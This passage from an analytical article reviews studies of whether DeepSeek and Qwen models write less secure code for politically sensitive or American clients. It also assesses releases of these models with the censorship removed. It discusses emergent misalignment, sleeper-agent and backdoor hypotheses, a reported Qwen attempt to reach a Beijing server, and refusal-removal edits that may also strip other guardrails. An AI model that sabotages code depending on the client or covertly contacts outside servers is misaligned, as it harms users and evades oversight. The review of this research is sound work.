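Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh tried to reproduce the effect as part of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Kroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four approaches:

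1. They followed CrowdStrike's method with two of its most prominent triggers and a control, using 20 tasks and five attempts at each. An LLM judge scored the code from 1 to 5.
2. They replaced the 1-to-5 scale with a yes-or-no question for each task, such as whether the code was open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input is run as a database command.
3. They checked whether the triggers made R1 a worse programmer in general, using problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and some longer software-engineering problems of their own.
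4. They ran the two triggers and the control on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that Meta and CrowdStrike developed together. It finds flaws with a program that checks code against fixed rules, so no LLM judge is involved.

None of the four showed a noticeable difference between the triggers and the control. In the third, R1 solved the problems normally even when the prompt described a company that promoted Falun Gong ideology and wanted to take over its Chinese competitors. It began to refuse only when the prompt also described the company as affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

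The result is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike's finding than it may seem, because the first approach produced only 100 responses for each condition. If the true rates were 19 and 27.2 percent, as CrowdStrike reported, a comparison of that size would show a significant difference (p ≤ 0.05) only about 28 percent of the time. Kroiz and Singh would have needed about 410 responses for each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

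Their baseline was also much higher. Counting scores of 3 or more as vulnerable, their judge rated about 85 percent of R1's code vulnerable without any trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. If a trigger increased the odds of a flaw by the same factor as CrowdStrike found for Tibet, the rate would rise from 85 to only about 90 percent.

Kroiz suggested that the tasks might have been too difficult or the judge's instructions poor. A commenter who read R1's responses disagreed, concluding that the code was "wildly insecure". Many of the tasks were short requests, such as a function that looks up a user in a database by name, and R1 often used an unsafe method. The gap between 19 and 85 percent for the same model shows how much the tasks and scoring affect the result, so CrowdStrike's baseline is not a general measure of how often R1 writes insecure code.

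Kroiz and Singh cautioned that they had no background in security, that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design, and that their failure might be due to their own approach. CrowdStrike published its full list of clients, with most company names removed, but not the 50 tasks, the judge's instructions or the responses. Anyone can download R1, but outsiders would need those materials to repeat the same test.

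Anyone replicating the test would also have to specify which copy of R1 they used. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics. R1's answers differed clearly from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but answers from the version hosted on Amazon's cloud did not. A team that tested the Amazon version for political effects on code might therefore find none.

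No one appears to have published a direct replication since, but the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton has run a related test on newer models, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026).

### Emergent misalignment and other explanations

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the pattern, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that the pattern is an accidental effect of training the model to follow the Party's values, which the Interim Measures give DeepSeek a reason to do. During that training, R1 may have learned to associate words such as "Falun Gong" and "Uyghurs" with something bad, and those associations may then have affected its code.

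Some details also make sabotage less plausible. A saboteur would want working code with a hidden flaw, but the Tibetan payment program wasn't valid PHP. When R1 openly refuses, the client knows to use another model. The rate of vulnerable code also rose by only a few percentage points for Tibetan clients, so if R1 is meant to harm them, it mostly fails. Still, these arguments can't rule out intent.

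CrowdStrike suggests that the behavior may be a case of emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues named the effect after they trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

A later study, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), lends some support to CrowdStrike's case. Researchers trained several models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary examples of helpful behavior. The models seemed well behaved in standard tests, but they gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding, and did so more often when the mixture had contained more insecure code. A few words in the system prompt can therefore bring out otherwise hidden bad behavior, including in a DeepSeek model.

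In these experiments, though, models trained on insecure code behaved badly elsewhere. CrowdStrike's hypothesis requires the reverse, that political training led to insecure code, and only for certain clients. In *Conditional misalignment*, the system prompt also resembled the training examples that had caused the bad behavior. Nobody has shown that R1's training contained anything connecting Uyghurs with bad programming.

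The preview gave two explanations other than the model turning against rebellious regions on its own. The sabotage could be deliberate, or the training data could be uneven, with code from projects in Tibet or Xinjiang worse than code from American ones. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that the most secure code in the test was for American clients. That fits uneven training data, but it would also fit if R1 handled familiar prompts better. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the *Post* that people had worried about political sabotage of code "largely without evidence". DeepSeek did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

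If a larger test confirms the effect, researchers could use open weights to distinguish some of these explanations. CrowdStrike reports that DeepSeek's distilled model based on Llama-70B showed nearly the same pattern as R1, often with more extreme results. Researchers could run the same tasks on that model and on the original Llama-3.3-70B. If only DeepSeek's version wrote worse code for Uyghurs, its fine-tuning must have caused the difference. This comparison would also take much less compute than running the full R1.

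Researchers could test emergent misalignment more directly by starting with a model whose code is equally secure for Taiwanese, Uyghur and neutral clients. They could fine-tune it on R1's stock answers about Taiwan, as Naseh and colleagues did with a Qwen model, and then ask it for code for the same clients. The training examples would contain no code, so any new security gap would have to come from the political training. If no gap appeared, even with much more political training, CrowdStrike's explanation would be much less plausible.

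Activation steering is another approach. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether changing their feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party altered the models' answers to 30 neutrally worded political questions. Researchers could try the same intervention while a model writes code for a client with no political connection. If strengthening the feature made that code less secure, Party alignment itself would be affecting the programming. The researchers would also have to strengthen some unrelated features by the same amount, because almost any large change to a model's activations can make its code worse.

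## Later tests of code written for different clients

In 2026, two companies looked for the effect CrowdStrike had reported in DeepSeek-R1. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that does technology work for the US government, tested five newer models. Hirundo, the Israeli cybersecurity startup, tested one model in more depth. Both reported that Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's model for programming, wrote less secure code for an American client. Hirundo's evidence is stronger because the company tried to break into the finished programs, but its main results come from only one kind of program.

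### Booz Allen's test of five models

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) with an American one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", as CrowdStrike's had. Most ended with a trigger phrase that named a client.

The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* lists 27 versions of this prompt. One named no client. The others named:

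- ten American clients, including a federal agency, a defense contractor and a bank
- the Chinese central government and engineers at three Chinese companies
- seven clients linked to subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, such as a Uyghur human rights group
- an organization affiliated with the Islamic State
- four clients with no political connection, such as a local restaurant and a football fan club

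In four of the eight tasks, the model had to write a new program, such as a login system or a web app with an administrators' page. In three others, it had to add a feature to an existing program. In the remaining one, it had to audit an app of about 700 lines in which Booz Allen had planted ten security flaws.

When the prompt named a US federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 130 percent higher than when it named no client. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rose much less, one by 20 percent and the other by 5. Kimi K2.5's score stayed the same, and Claude's fell by 18 percent.

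Booz Allen describes Qwen's result as 130 percent more vulnerabilities, and CBS News repeated that description. But the chart shows the change in a score, and Booz Allen doesn't explain how it calculated the score, except to say that several independent methods contributed. The score might count flaws, weight them by severity, or divide them by the length of the program, and these could give very different results. For example, if Qwen writes longer programs for a government, a plain count of flaws could rise even if the number of flaws per line stayed the same.

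### The results Booz Allen left out

Booz Allen published no confidence intervals, significance tests or raw counts for these percentages. It made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, and it attributes the difference to refusals. Refusals can't explain the whole difference, because 70 percent of the runs went unscored, while the five models refused only about 35 percent of requests on average in a separate test designed to provoke refusals. Many of the unscored runs were probably audits or refusal tests, which don't produce a new program to score.

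If the 1,016 programs were spread evenly over five models and 27 prompts, each combination would have seven or eight. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so the comparison for the federal agency may be based on more programs than that.

A hypothetical example shows what samples of that size can detect. Suppose a model's programs have two flaws on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and Booz Allen compared 15 programs for the agency with 15 for no client. The standard error of the difference would be

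√(1.5²/15 + 1.5²/15) ≈ 0.55 flaws

or about 27 percent of the average. A rise of 130 percent would be nearly five standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce. Rises of 5 and 20 percent would be less than one standard error, as would a fall of 18 percent.

The true figures may be quite different, but Claude's result is a reason for caution. If its 18 percent fall was due to chance, the rises of 5 and 20 percent mean very little. If the fall was real, a model can respond to a government client without any Chinese political training. Booz Allen's claim that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the US government therefore depends mostly on Qwen's result.

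The most important comparison is missing even for Qwen's large rise, because Booz Allen included a prompt for the Chinese central government but published no security result for it. If Qwen's score rose just as much for that client, the cause would be something about government clients in general. For instance, Qwen might add more features for them, which would create more opportunities for mistakes. Booz Allen also left out separate results for the fan club and the other neutral clients. Those results would show how much the score changes when a prompt names any client at all.

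Booz Allen's tasks included a PHP program for PayPal payments, and its clients included a financial institution in Tibet. CrowdStrike had used that combination in its best-known example of R1's behavior, but Booz Allen gave no figures for how DeepSeek V4-Pro or any other model handled it.

In some experiments, Booz Allen replaced the short trigger phrase with one of five personas. The neutral persona was just a senior software engineer. The American persona worked for a defense contractor, had to meet several named security standards and took pride in "hardened, production-grade code". Any difference between their results could come from the nationality, the industry or the security instructions. Booz Allen also wrote a better-matched pair, with one engineer at a Chinese state-owned telecom company and another at an American telecom company, both with security instructions, but it published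 no separate results for them.

Booz Allen also didn't publish how many of the ten planted flaws each model found for each client in the audit task. Those counts could have provided a particularly clear measure, because Booz Allen had planted the flaws itself and didn't need a vulnerability score to tell whether a model had found them.

Booz Allen also concludes that the Chinese models wrote less secure code in general. But Help Net Security noted that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's.

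### Refusals about China and Russia

For its refusal test, Booz Allen wrote requests for US government work on subjects sensitive to Beijing and paired most of them with equivalent requests about Russia. In one pair, the model had to build a tool for detecting either Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, or Cozy Bear, which works for Russian intelligence. A model that refuses only the Volt Typhoon request is treating China differently, while a refusal of both is probably due to the type of work.

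Booz Allen's own refusal rates contradict its claim that every Chinese model complied with the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases". If the claim were true, all four Chinese models would have refused 100 percent of the China-related tasks. Help Net Security reports mean refusal rates on those tasks of 80 percent for MiniMax, 54 percent for Qwen, 32 percent for Kimi and 8 percent for DeepSeek, compared with 2 percent for Claude.

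The numbers still don't fit if the averages include the Russian requests. Booz Allen's list has 11 prompts about China and nine about Russia, so a model that refused every China prompt and no Russia prompt would have a refusal rate of 55 percent. Qwen's rate is close to that, but MiniMax's is too high, and Kimi's and DeepSeek's are far too low. Booz Allen may have meant that each China prompt drew at least one refusal over repeated attempts. That would be a much weaker claim, since DeepSeek would still have complied more than nine times out of ten.

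Two of the China prompts have no Russian counterpart. One is for a secure messaging app for Uyghurs abroad, and the other is for an app that Chinese whistleblowers could use to contact a US agency. Booz Allen nevertheless uses a request for a whistleblower platform as the example on its refusal chart.

MiniMax's high refusal rate may have little to do with China. Seven of the 11 China prompts concern military systems or operations, such as an audit of a weapon's targeting software. In another test, Booz Allen asked MiniMax for air-defense code under a generic system prompt. The model's reasoning trace cited a rule against "Assistance with military or warfare activities", although it still wrote the code. A model trained on such a rule might refuse the Russian military requests too. Booz Allen ran those requests but published no refusal rates for them, so readers can't make the comparison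 the pairs were designed for.

Some of the reasoning traces are better evidence of political refusals. When Booz Allen asked DeepSeek V4-Pro to build a web app for a Falun Gong organization, the trace included the statement that Falun Gong "is banned in China" and the conclusion that it was better to decline. Kimi also cited Chinese law when it refused such requests. These refusals resemble R1's in CrowdStrike's test. But Booz Allen used both cloud APIs and local copies and didn't separate the results, so service filters may have contributed to the refusal rates.

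Booz Allen says it found no backdoors and has no proof that anyone introduced the code flaws intentionally. It still recommends banning the Chinese models it tested from use in US government and critical infrastructure work. The company sells AI evaluation services and has invested in tools for testing foreign models, so it could profit from the concerns its study raises.

### Hirundo's attacks on working apps

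Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, describes how Hirundo ran its own copy of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct and repeatedly asked it for the same web service, where users sign up, log in and store a private secret. Only the client in the system prompt changed. The model wrote 190 apps for a US defense contractor, 190 for a Chinese defense contractor and 190 for a Hong Kong democracy advocacy group. For comparison, it also wrote 190 with no client and 190 for a football fan club.

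The task came from BaxBench, a public benchmark by ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar. BaxBench starts each app and runs ready-made attacks against it. Hirundo counted an app as hackable if at least one attack worked. It also recorded whether any logged-in user could read everyone else's secrets.

A successful attack on a running app is much better evidence of a flaw than an LLM judge's score, which can be wrong, as CrowdStrike's sometimes was. The result doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the code or on a client's name in a comment, and other researchers can repeat the attack.

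BaxBench finds only the flaws that its attacks exploit, so an app that withstands them may still be insecure. This gap would distort the comparison if Qwen tended to make different kinds of mistakes for different clients.

Broken apps are a more serious problem. An attacker can't steal secrets from an app that doesn't start, so a model could seem to write safer code for a client only because more of that client's apps fail. BaxBench's leaderboard scores only apps that pass a full check of their functions. Hirundo used a looser rule because the full check would have excluded most of this small model's apps. It required only that a hackable app be a live service where users could sign up and log in.

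Under the looser rule, a tester needs to know how many apps ran for each client. Suppose 80 percent of the apps for the American contractor ran, compared with 67 percent for the Chinese one, and attacks broke into seven out of eight running apps in both groups. Then 70 percent of all the American apps and 59 percent of all the Chinese apps would be hackable, even though the working apps were equally insecure.

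Those percentages match Hirundo's results, as reported in Russian by *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026). Hirundo describes the difference as a 19 percent increase, as does Arghire (2026) in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*. This is a relative increase, calculated from a gap of 11 percentage points.

If each percentage is based on 190 apps, attacks succeeded against about 133 American apps and 112 Chinese ones. A simple test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.02, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 21 points. The true effect could be very small or about twice the reported size.

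Hirundo also reports that apps for the Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to leak every user's secrets. Whether chance could explain that increase depends on the starting rate. With 190 apps in each group, a 28 percent increase could easily be chance if the rate rose from 10 to 12.8 percent (p ≈ 0.4), but is unlikely to be if it rose from 50 to 64 percent (p ≈ 0.006).

In a smaller test, Hirundo added an instruction to write secure code. Apps written for the US contractor were still 27 percent more likely to be hackable than those for neutral clients, but the comparison used only 70 apps for the contractor and 140 for neutral clients. If the neutral rate was 50 percent, for example, the p-value would be about 0.06. Luria concludes that asking for secure code didn't help, but a gap between clients can persist even if the instruction makes all the apps safer.

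These headline results use different comparisons. For hackability, Hirundo compared the American contractor with the Chinese one, but switched to neutral clients after adding the security instruction. For the Hong Kong group, it highlighted leaks instead of hackability. The four groups of clients and two measures allow 12 comparisons even without the security instruction. Unless Hirundo chose its comparisons before it saw the data, the p-values above make the results look stronger than they are.

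### The bias from choosing the clearest task

The choice of task can exaggerate an effect in the same way. Hirundo used ten other coding tasks to check whether its modified model still built working apps, but its three headline gaps all come from the app that stores secrets. If Hirundo chose that app because it showed the clearest gap of the eleven tasks, the true gap is probably smaller than reported.

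Suppose a company tests 11 tasks, with 190 apps per client for each task, and the client makes no difference to the results. The measured gap for each task will still vary by chance, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The largest of the 11 gaps in the expected direction will average about 1.6 standard errors, or 8 points. The chance that it will be at least 11 points, the gap Hirundo reported, is roughly one in eight.

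The company can avoid this bias by using one set of apps to choose the task and a new set to measure the gap. The new result would be a fair estimate for that task, but not for typical programming work, because the company picked the task for its unusually large gap.

Hirundo had a commercial reason to look for a clear gap, because it published these results alongside a modified version of Qwen3-Coder that it says fixes the problem. Luria doesn't settle on a cause, but compares the original to a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. The Russian report notes that the gap doesn't prove the model deliberately favored either client.

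Booz Allen reported finding no backdoors, and CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, so Luria overstates their studies by calling them "early evidence of backdoors". Hirundo ruled out outside filters by running Qwen itself, but CrowdStrike had already tested R1 without DeepSeek's app or API, which casts doubt on Luria's claim that Hirundo was the first to show that the weakness is in a model's weights.

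### Comparing the three studies

Booz Allen describes its findings as consistent with other research, and Luria writes that the earlier claim held up under a stricter test. But the three studies tested different clients and used different measures:

| Study | Model | Client | Compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1 | Industrial control system in Tibet | No client | Responses an LLM judge rated vulnerable | 27.2% against 19% |
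| Booz Allen | Qwen3-Coder | US federal agency | No client | Vulnerability score | 130% higher |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder-30B | US defense contractor | Chinese defense contractor | Apps with at least one successful attack | 70% against 59% |

In CrowdStrike's test, R1 wrote its most secure code for Americans, according to Tom's Hardware, but Qwen did worse for American clients in both 2026 studies. Since different companies made R1 and Qwen, all of these results could be correct. But they don't support a general rule that Chinese models write worse code for American clients. The 2026 figures for American clients also don't confirm CrowdStrike's finding about Tibet.

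The two Qwen studies are the closest to a replication, although they may not have used the same model. Alibaba offers Qwen3-Coder in several sizes, and Booz Allen doesn't specify which size it tested.

The reported increases of 130 and 19 percent also aren't directly comparable. The share of hackable apps started at 59 percent and can't exceed 100 percent, so its largest possible relative increase was 69 percent, while a vulnerability score may have no upper limit.

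The results can be roughly compared by assuming that exploitable flaws occur independently. If an app has *m* of them on average, the share of apps with at least one is 1 − e^(−m). A share of 59 percent then corresponds to an average of 0.89 flaws per app, and 70 percent to 1.20. That increase of about 35 percent is still far below 130 percent. Hirundo also used a Chinese contractor for comparison, whereas Booz Allen used no client.

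### A design that could settle the question

In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the security of Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Researchers could test this much more convincingly with methods that already exist:

1. **Preregister the study.** Before generating any code, they would publish the tasks, the clients, the main comparison and the sample size. They would draw the tasks at random from a public benchmark such as BaxBench, so that nobody could select the clearest one afterward.
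2. **Match the clients.** Each prompt would name the same type of client and change only the country. A set of defense contractors could come from the United States, China, France, India, Brazil, Japan, Kenya and Turkey. The Hong Kong democracy group would need counterparts too, perhaps in Canada and Ghana.
3. **Include non-Chinese models.** The researchers would run local copies of Chinese and non-Chinese models of similar size, with no outside filters.
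4. **Attack every working app.** For each client, they would report how many requests the model refused, how many apps failed to run, and how many of the running apps an attack broke into.
5. **Publish the outputs.** Other teams would get the prompts, code, attack results and analysis program.

Testing several countries would show whether a gap comes from worse code for American clients or better code for Chinese ones. If apps for French and Brazilian clients were as insecure as those for American clients, the Chinese clients would be the exception. The researchers could also shuffle the country labels within each task, as Eren and colleagues did, to see how much variation chance alone produces.

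The study would need to be larger than Hirundo's. A simple comparison needs about 290 apps per client for an 80 percent chance of detecting an 11-point gap, and about 1,500 for a five-point gap. Thirty tasks with 50 attempts each would provide 1,500 apps per client, or 12,000 for eight clients. The final number of apps would depend on how much the gap varied between tasks. Outside teams can run the 30-billion-parameter model themselves, using commands Qwen provides.

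If Chinese models wrote less secure code for American clients across many tasks but non-Chinese models did not, political training would become a much more plausible explanation. If all the models showed the same gap, the cause would more likely be something common to their training data. Neither result would show what anyone at Alibaba intended.

A recent dispute over another Qwen model shows why publishing the outputs matters. In October 2026, the Canadian AI developer Cohere reported that the model had tried to send a test string to a server in Beijing, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Critics objected that Cohere's follow-up tests had steered the model toward doing this instead of measuring how often it did so unprompted. After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere uploaded the raw traces. If Booz Allen and Hirundo released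 all their generated programs, outsiders could attack the same code and check the reported gaps without running the models.

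## Models released with the censorship removed

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it, and publish the result. Since 2024, companies and hobbyists have released versions of DeepSeek and Qwen models with the political censorship supposedly removed. Their published scores look excellent, but nearly all come from the people who modified the models.

### Four routes to a less censored model

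The most direct way to remove censorship is to train the model further on full answers to the questions it censors. An early example is Perplexity's *R1 1776*, a version of DeepSeek-R1 released in February 2025. Human experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. Perplexity built a classifier to recognize those topics in several languages, then used it to search prompts from users who had given permission.

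The search produced 40,000 prompts, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes the next step as fine-tuning on curated question-answer pairs. This kind of training can teach a model new facts and change weights anywhere in the network. Nous Research, an AI lab in Texas, later retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on about 52.8 million tokens and named the result Arete-27B, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*.

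Leonard Lin modified Qwen 2 using a method that doesn't require new answers. He used one list of prompts that the model refused and another of harmless ones. The method finds the direction in the model's activations that separates the two lists, then changes the weights so that the model can no longer use that direction. This can stop the model from refusing, but it doesn't add facts or correct falsehoods the model has learned. In *Evaling and unaligning Chinese LLM censorship*, Lin suggested that anyone continuing his work use another round of training to fix the "problematic answers".

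Interpretic AI published an edited Qwen3.8-27B on October 31, 2026. The company describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has released no paper or code, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). The edit may or may not resemble Lin's.

Unlearning is extra training that makes an unwanted behavior less likely while trying to keep the model's other abilities intact. Hirundo used it on Qwen3-Coder, the model whose code it had tested for different clients. Keeping the other abilities is the hard part because, as the company's chief executive, Ben Luria, told CBS News, "Everything in a model is entangled with a lot of other things".

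The last route, distillation, leaves the Chinese model unchanged and trains a different model on its outputs. In July 2026, the San Francisco AI lab CTGT trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on DeepSeek V4 Flash's outputs for finance problems. GPT-OSS-120B had no Chinese censorship beforehand, and CTGT wanted to test whether the finance training would introduce it.

### What the before-and-after scores measure

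Three publishers have each tested Qwen3.8-27B before and after changing it. One made *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA*, an adapter (a small set of extra weights that users load on top of an unchanged model). The table also includes Hirundo's Qwen3-Coder.

| Modified model | What the publisher counted | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic's Qwen3.8-27B | Censored answers to 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 86.7% (98) | 3.5% (4) |
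| Arete-27B, from Qwen3.8-27B | Answers containing propaganda | 22% | 1% |
| BigBubba, on Qwen3.8-27B | Failures to confirm sensitive facts, out of 18 | 44% (8) | 33% (6) |
| Hirundo's Qwen3-Coder-30B | Censorship, bias or propaganda in answers to 500 questions | 46.6% (233) | 4.0% (20) |

The original Qwen3.8-27B scored 87, 22 or 44 percent, depending on who tested it. The publishers asked different questions and counted different failures, so a buyer can't conclude from Arete's 1 percent and Interpretic's 3.5 percent that Arete is less censored.

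Even one company's figures can vary this much. The last row uses CCPC-500, a set of 500 questions that Hirundo wrote itself. Luria gave CBS News different figures for Qwen on "sensitive political prompts", 89.8 percent before modification and 2.8 percent after. The two rates before modification may describe different Qwen models or different selections of questions.

Interpretic at least used Pan and Xu's questions from *PNAS Nexus* rather than writing its own. But the questions had been public since February, and without a paper or code, outsiders can't tell whether Interpretic also used them to design its edit. The company doesn't identify the language model that graded the answers or say whether people checked any of its grades. A model with no censorship left could score 3.5 or 4 percent if the grader wrongly flags a few percent of honest answers, and so could a model with a lot of censorship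 left if the grader misses subtle slant.

The fall from 98 censored answers to 4 is far too large to be chance, and anyone can download both models and repeat the test. But according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, nobody outside Interpretic and Hirundo had published a replication of either company's results by November 1.

Even a perfect judge of censorship wouldn't show whether the new answers are true. Interpretic itself warns that a substantive answer may be wrong. When Frank removed the political direction from Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing but answered a question about Tiananmen by describing Pearl Harbor.

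Perplexity calls R1 1776 "unbiased, accurate, and factual". The company tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, but its human annotators and LLM judges measured how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitized answer, so a confident falsehood could pass. Perplexity reported that accurate, well-reasoned answers to the censored prompts were hard to find, and The Decoder notes that the company hasn't disclosed where it got them. A better test would compare each answer with a list of verified facts, as Casademunt and colleagues did for the original Qwen models.

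Results also depend on how the questions are worded. *Bubba-Qwen3.6-27B-LoRA*, by the hobbyist nbeerbower, reports results for Qwen3.6-27B with and without an adapter. When the prompt named the event, the adapter raised the average number of facts the model confirmed from 8.4 to 13.6 out of 18. On four neutral questions that test which facts the model volunteers, such as "What happened in Beijing during June 1989?", the score rose only from 0 to 0.6.

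A user who had never heard of the massacre might therefore learn nothing about it, even though one who already knew of it would notice a big improvement. Pan and Xu's questions all name the person or event, so Interpretic's result can't show whether its model mentions anything it wasn't asked about. nbeerbower also found that the same prompt could produce a whitewash, a refusal or the truth on different runs, and so asked every question five times.

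Some publishers also aren't aiming for neutrality. Nous Research says it trained Arete "to reinforce Western values", and Hirundo calls its model "Westernized". This matters little when a model is asked how many people died in the Great Leap Forward, but when asked about Taiwan's status, a model could replace Beijing's position with Washington's and score better as a result.

### Refusals worth keeping

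Lin built his edit by comparing prompts about China with harmless prompts, so the direction he removed may represent refusal in general. A model without it might also help with a cyberattack. A commenter on CTGT's announcement of its results, who had tried models edited in a similar way, wrote that they would joke about China's leader and would also readily help with cybersecurity tasks they used to refuse. This is an anecdote about other people's models, but a publisher who tests only political questions would not detect such a change.

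nbeerbower did check, using two requests that the model should refuse, and the modified Qwen3.6 refused both on all five attempts. Even so, two requests are too few to provide much reassurance, because a model could refuse both every time and still help with other harmful tasks.

Rager and colleagues ran a broader check with a topic crawler, which looks for whatever a model refuses. They used it to compare a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 with R1-70B, DeepSeek's distilled model. Both refused requests about human trafficking, harassment and fraud, but the crawler found refusals about drugs and academic dishonesty only in R1-70B. Perplexity's training may have weakened those refusals as a side effect, although Llama-3.3, which DeepSeek had used to make R1-70B, didn't show them either.

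Developers can easily strip out Chinese censorship, and Semafor concludes that they can strip out other guardrails just as easily. Nous Research similarly describes the values in any open model as "one fine-tune away". The results for R1 1776 suggest that developers can remove political refusals without removing other guardrails, but someone who wants to remove those too can use the same methods.

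### Political refusals in a compressed copy of R1 1776

The crawler also found political refusals that Perplexity's test had missed, but Rager and colleagues describe this result in two ways. In the abstract, they call R1 1776 "robust to censorship" and attribute the refusals aligned with the Chinese Communist Party to a quantized copy. In the introduction, they report a substantial body of refusals reflecting Party censorship and don't limit them to that copy. The abstract's narrower claim is safer to rely on.

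Quantization makes a model smaller by storing each weight less precisely. The copy in this study used 8 bits per weight, which allows only 256 different values. If those values are 0.004 apart, for example, weights of 0.099 and 0.101 both become 0.100, so fine-tuning that moved a weight from one to the other would be lost. For a weight near a rounding boundary, the same small change can shift the stored value by a full 0.004, so rounding distorts the new training without erasing all of it. This could explain why some refusals came back, though crawling the same model at several levels of precision would be a better test.

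Many users will run a quantized copy because the full-precision model is so large. The main R1 1776 has 671 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or about 1.3 terabytes, and an 8-bit copy takes half of that. By November 2025, its Hugging Face page linked to 12 quantized versions. The crawl covered only the 70-billion-parameter model, and quantization may affect the larger one less. But Perplexity's score for the original files doesn't show whether the compressed copies are censored.

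### Whether Hirundo removed the code gap

Hirundo also claims that its unlearning fixed Qwen3-Coder's tendency to write less secure code for some clients. The company had highlighted three gaps between clients in the original model. In one, 70 percent of the apps written for a US defense contractor were hackable, compared with 59 percent for a Chinese one. After the modification, none of the three gaps was statistically significant.

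A gap can lose its significance without changing much. Suppose Hirundo tested 190 apps per client again and found that 66 percent of the American contractor's apps were hackable, compared with 58 percent of the Chinese contractor's. The p-value for this 8-point gap would be about 0.11, so it wouldn't count as significant. But the gap would have shrunk by only 3 points. Each gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so the standard error of the change is

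√(4.9² + 5.0²) ≈ 7 points

A change of 3 points could easily occur by chance between two tests of the same model. Even if the gap had fallen from 11 points to zero, the p-value for the change would be about 0.12, so with samples this small, Hirundo could hardly have shown that its modification reduced the gap.

Hirundo picked this task because it had the clearest gap in a small trial of 11, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. If the apps from that trial are among the 190, a new batch from the unmodified model would probably also show a smaller gap. To separate this effect from that of unlearning, Hirundo would need to generate new apps with both models and test whether the gaps differ. It would also need a third model given the same amount of extra training on something unrelated, since any further training might change how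 Qwen responds to clients.

In another comparison, the modified model's apps for the US defense contractor were still significantly more hackable than those for a neutral client. Hirundo interprets this to mean that the code's security now depends on the client's type of organization rather than its country.

The gap between the two contractors could also have narrowed because the modified model wrote worse code for the Chinese contractor. On ten other programming tasks, it produced about the same shares of working and hackable apps as the original. The unlearning evidently did little harm to its programming, but didn't make its code more secure in general.

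Hirundo argues that the modified model's results prove the code gap is in the weights. Any real gap had to be there already, because the company ran its own copy of Qwen with no outside filter. A reliable fall in the gap after political unlearning would be more interesting because it would show that the censorship and the insecure code share a cause, but the published results don't show this.

### Why DeepSeek's distilled models refuse and CTGT's does not

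CTGT tested its distilled model with 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt about China and one about a similar subject elsewhere. For example, CTGT paired the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. This design separates reluctance to discuss China from a general reluctance to discuss atrocities. Four LLM judges from different companies scored each answer from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely (r = 0.948) with 96 human scores.

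CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, posting as cgorlla, reported in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* that DeepSeek V4 Flash had a gap of 45.45 points between Chinese and other subjects on the main political pairs. For every model CTGT had trained on DeepSeek's outputs, the gap was within one point of the original American model's. According to Semafor, when researchers asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed. The distilled model answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

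DeepSeek's own distilled models seem to contradict this. Rager and colleagues found political refusals in R1-70B that Llama-3.3 lacked, and Cyberey and Evans found refusals and pro-government answers in the models based on Qwen. *R1dacted* found very few such responses, perhaps because of its prompt format.

The training data can explain much of it:

| | DeepSeek's distilled models | CTGT's distilled model |
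|---|---|---|
| Teacher | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Starting model | Qwen or Llama | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Training examples | About 800,000 | A few hundred |
| Subjects | Reasoning problems and general-purpose requests | Finance |
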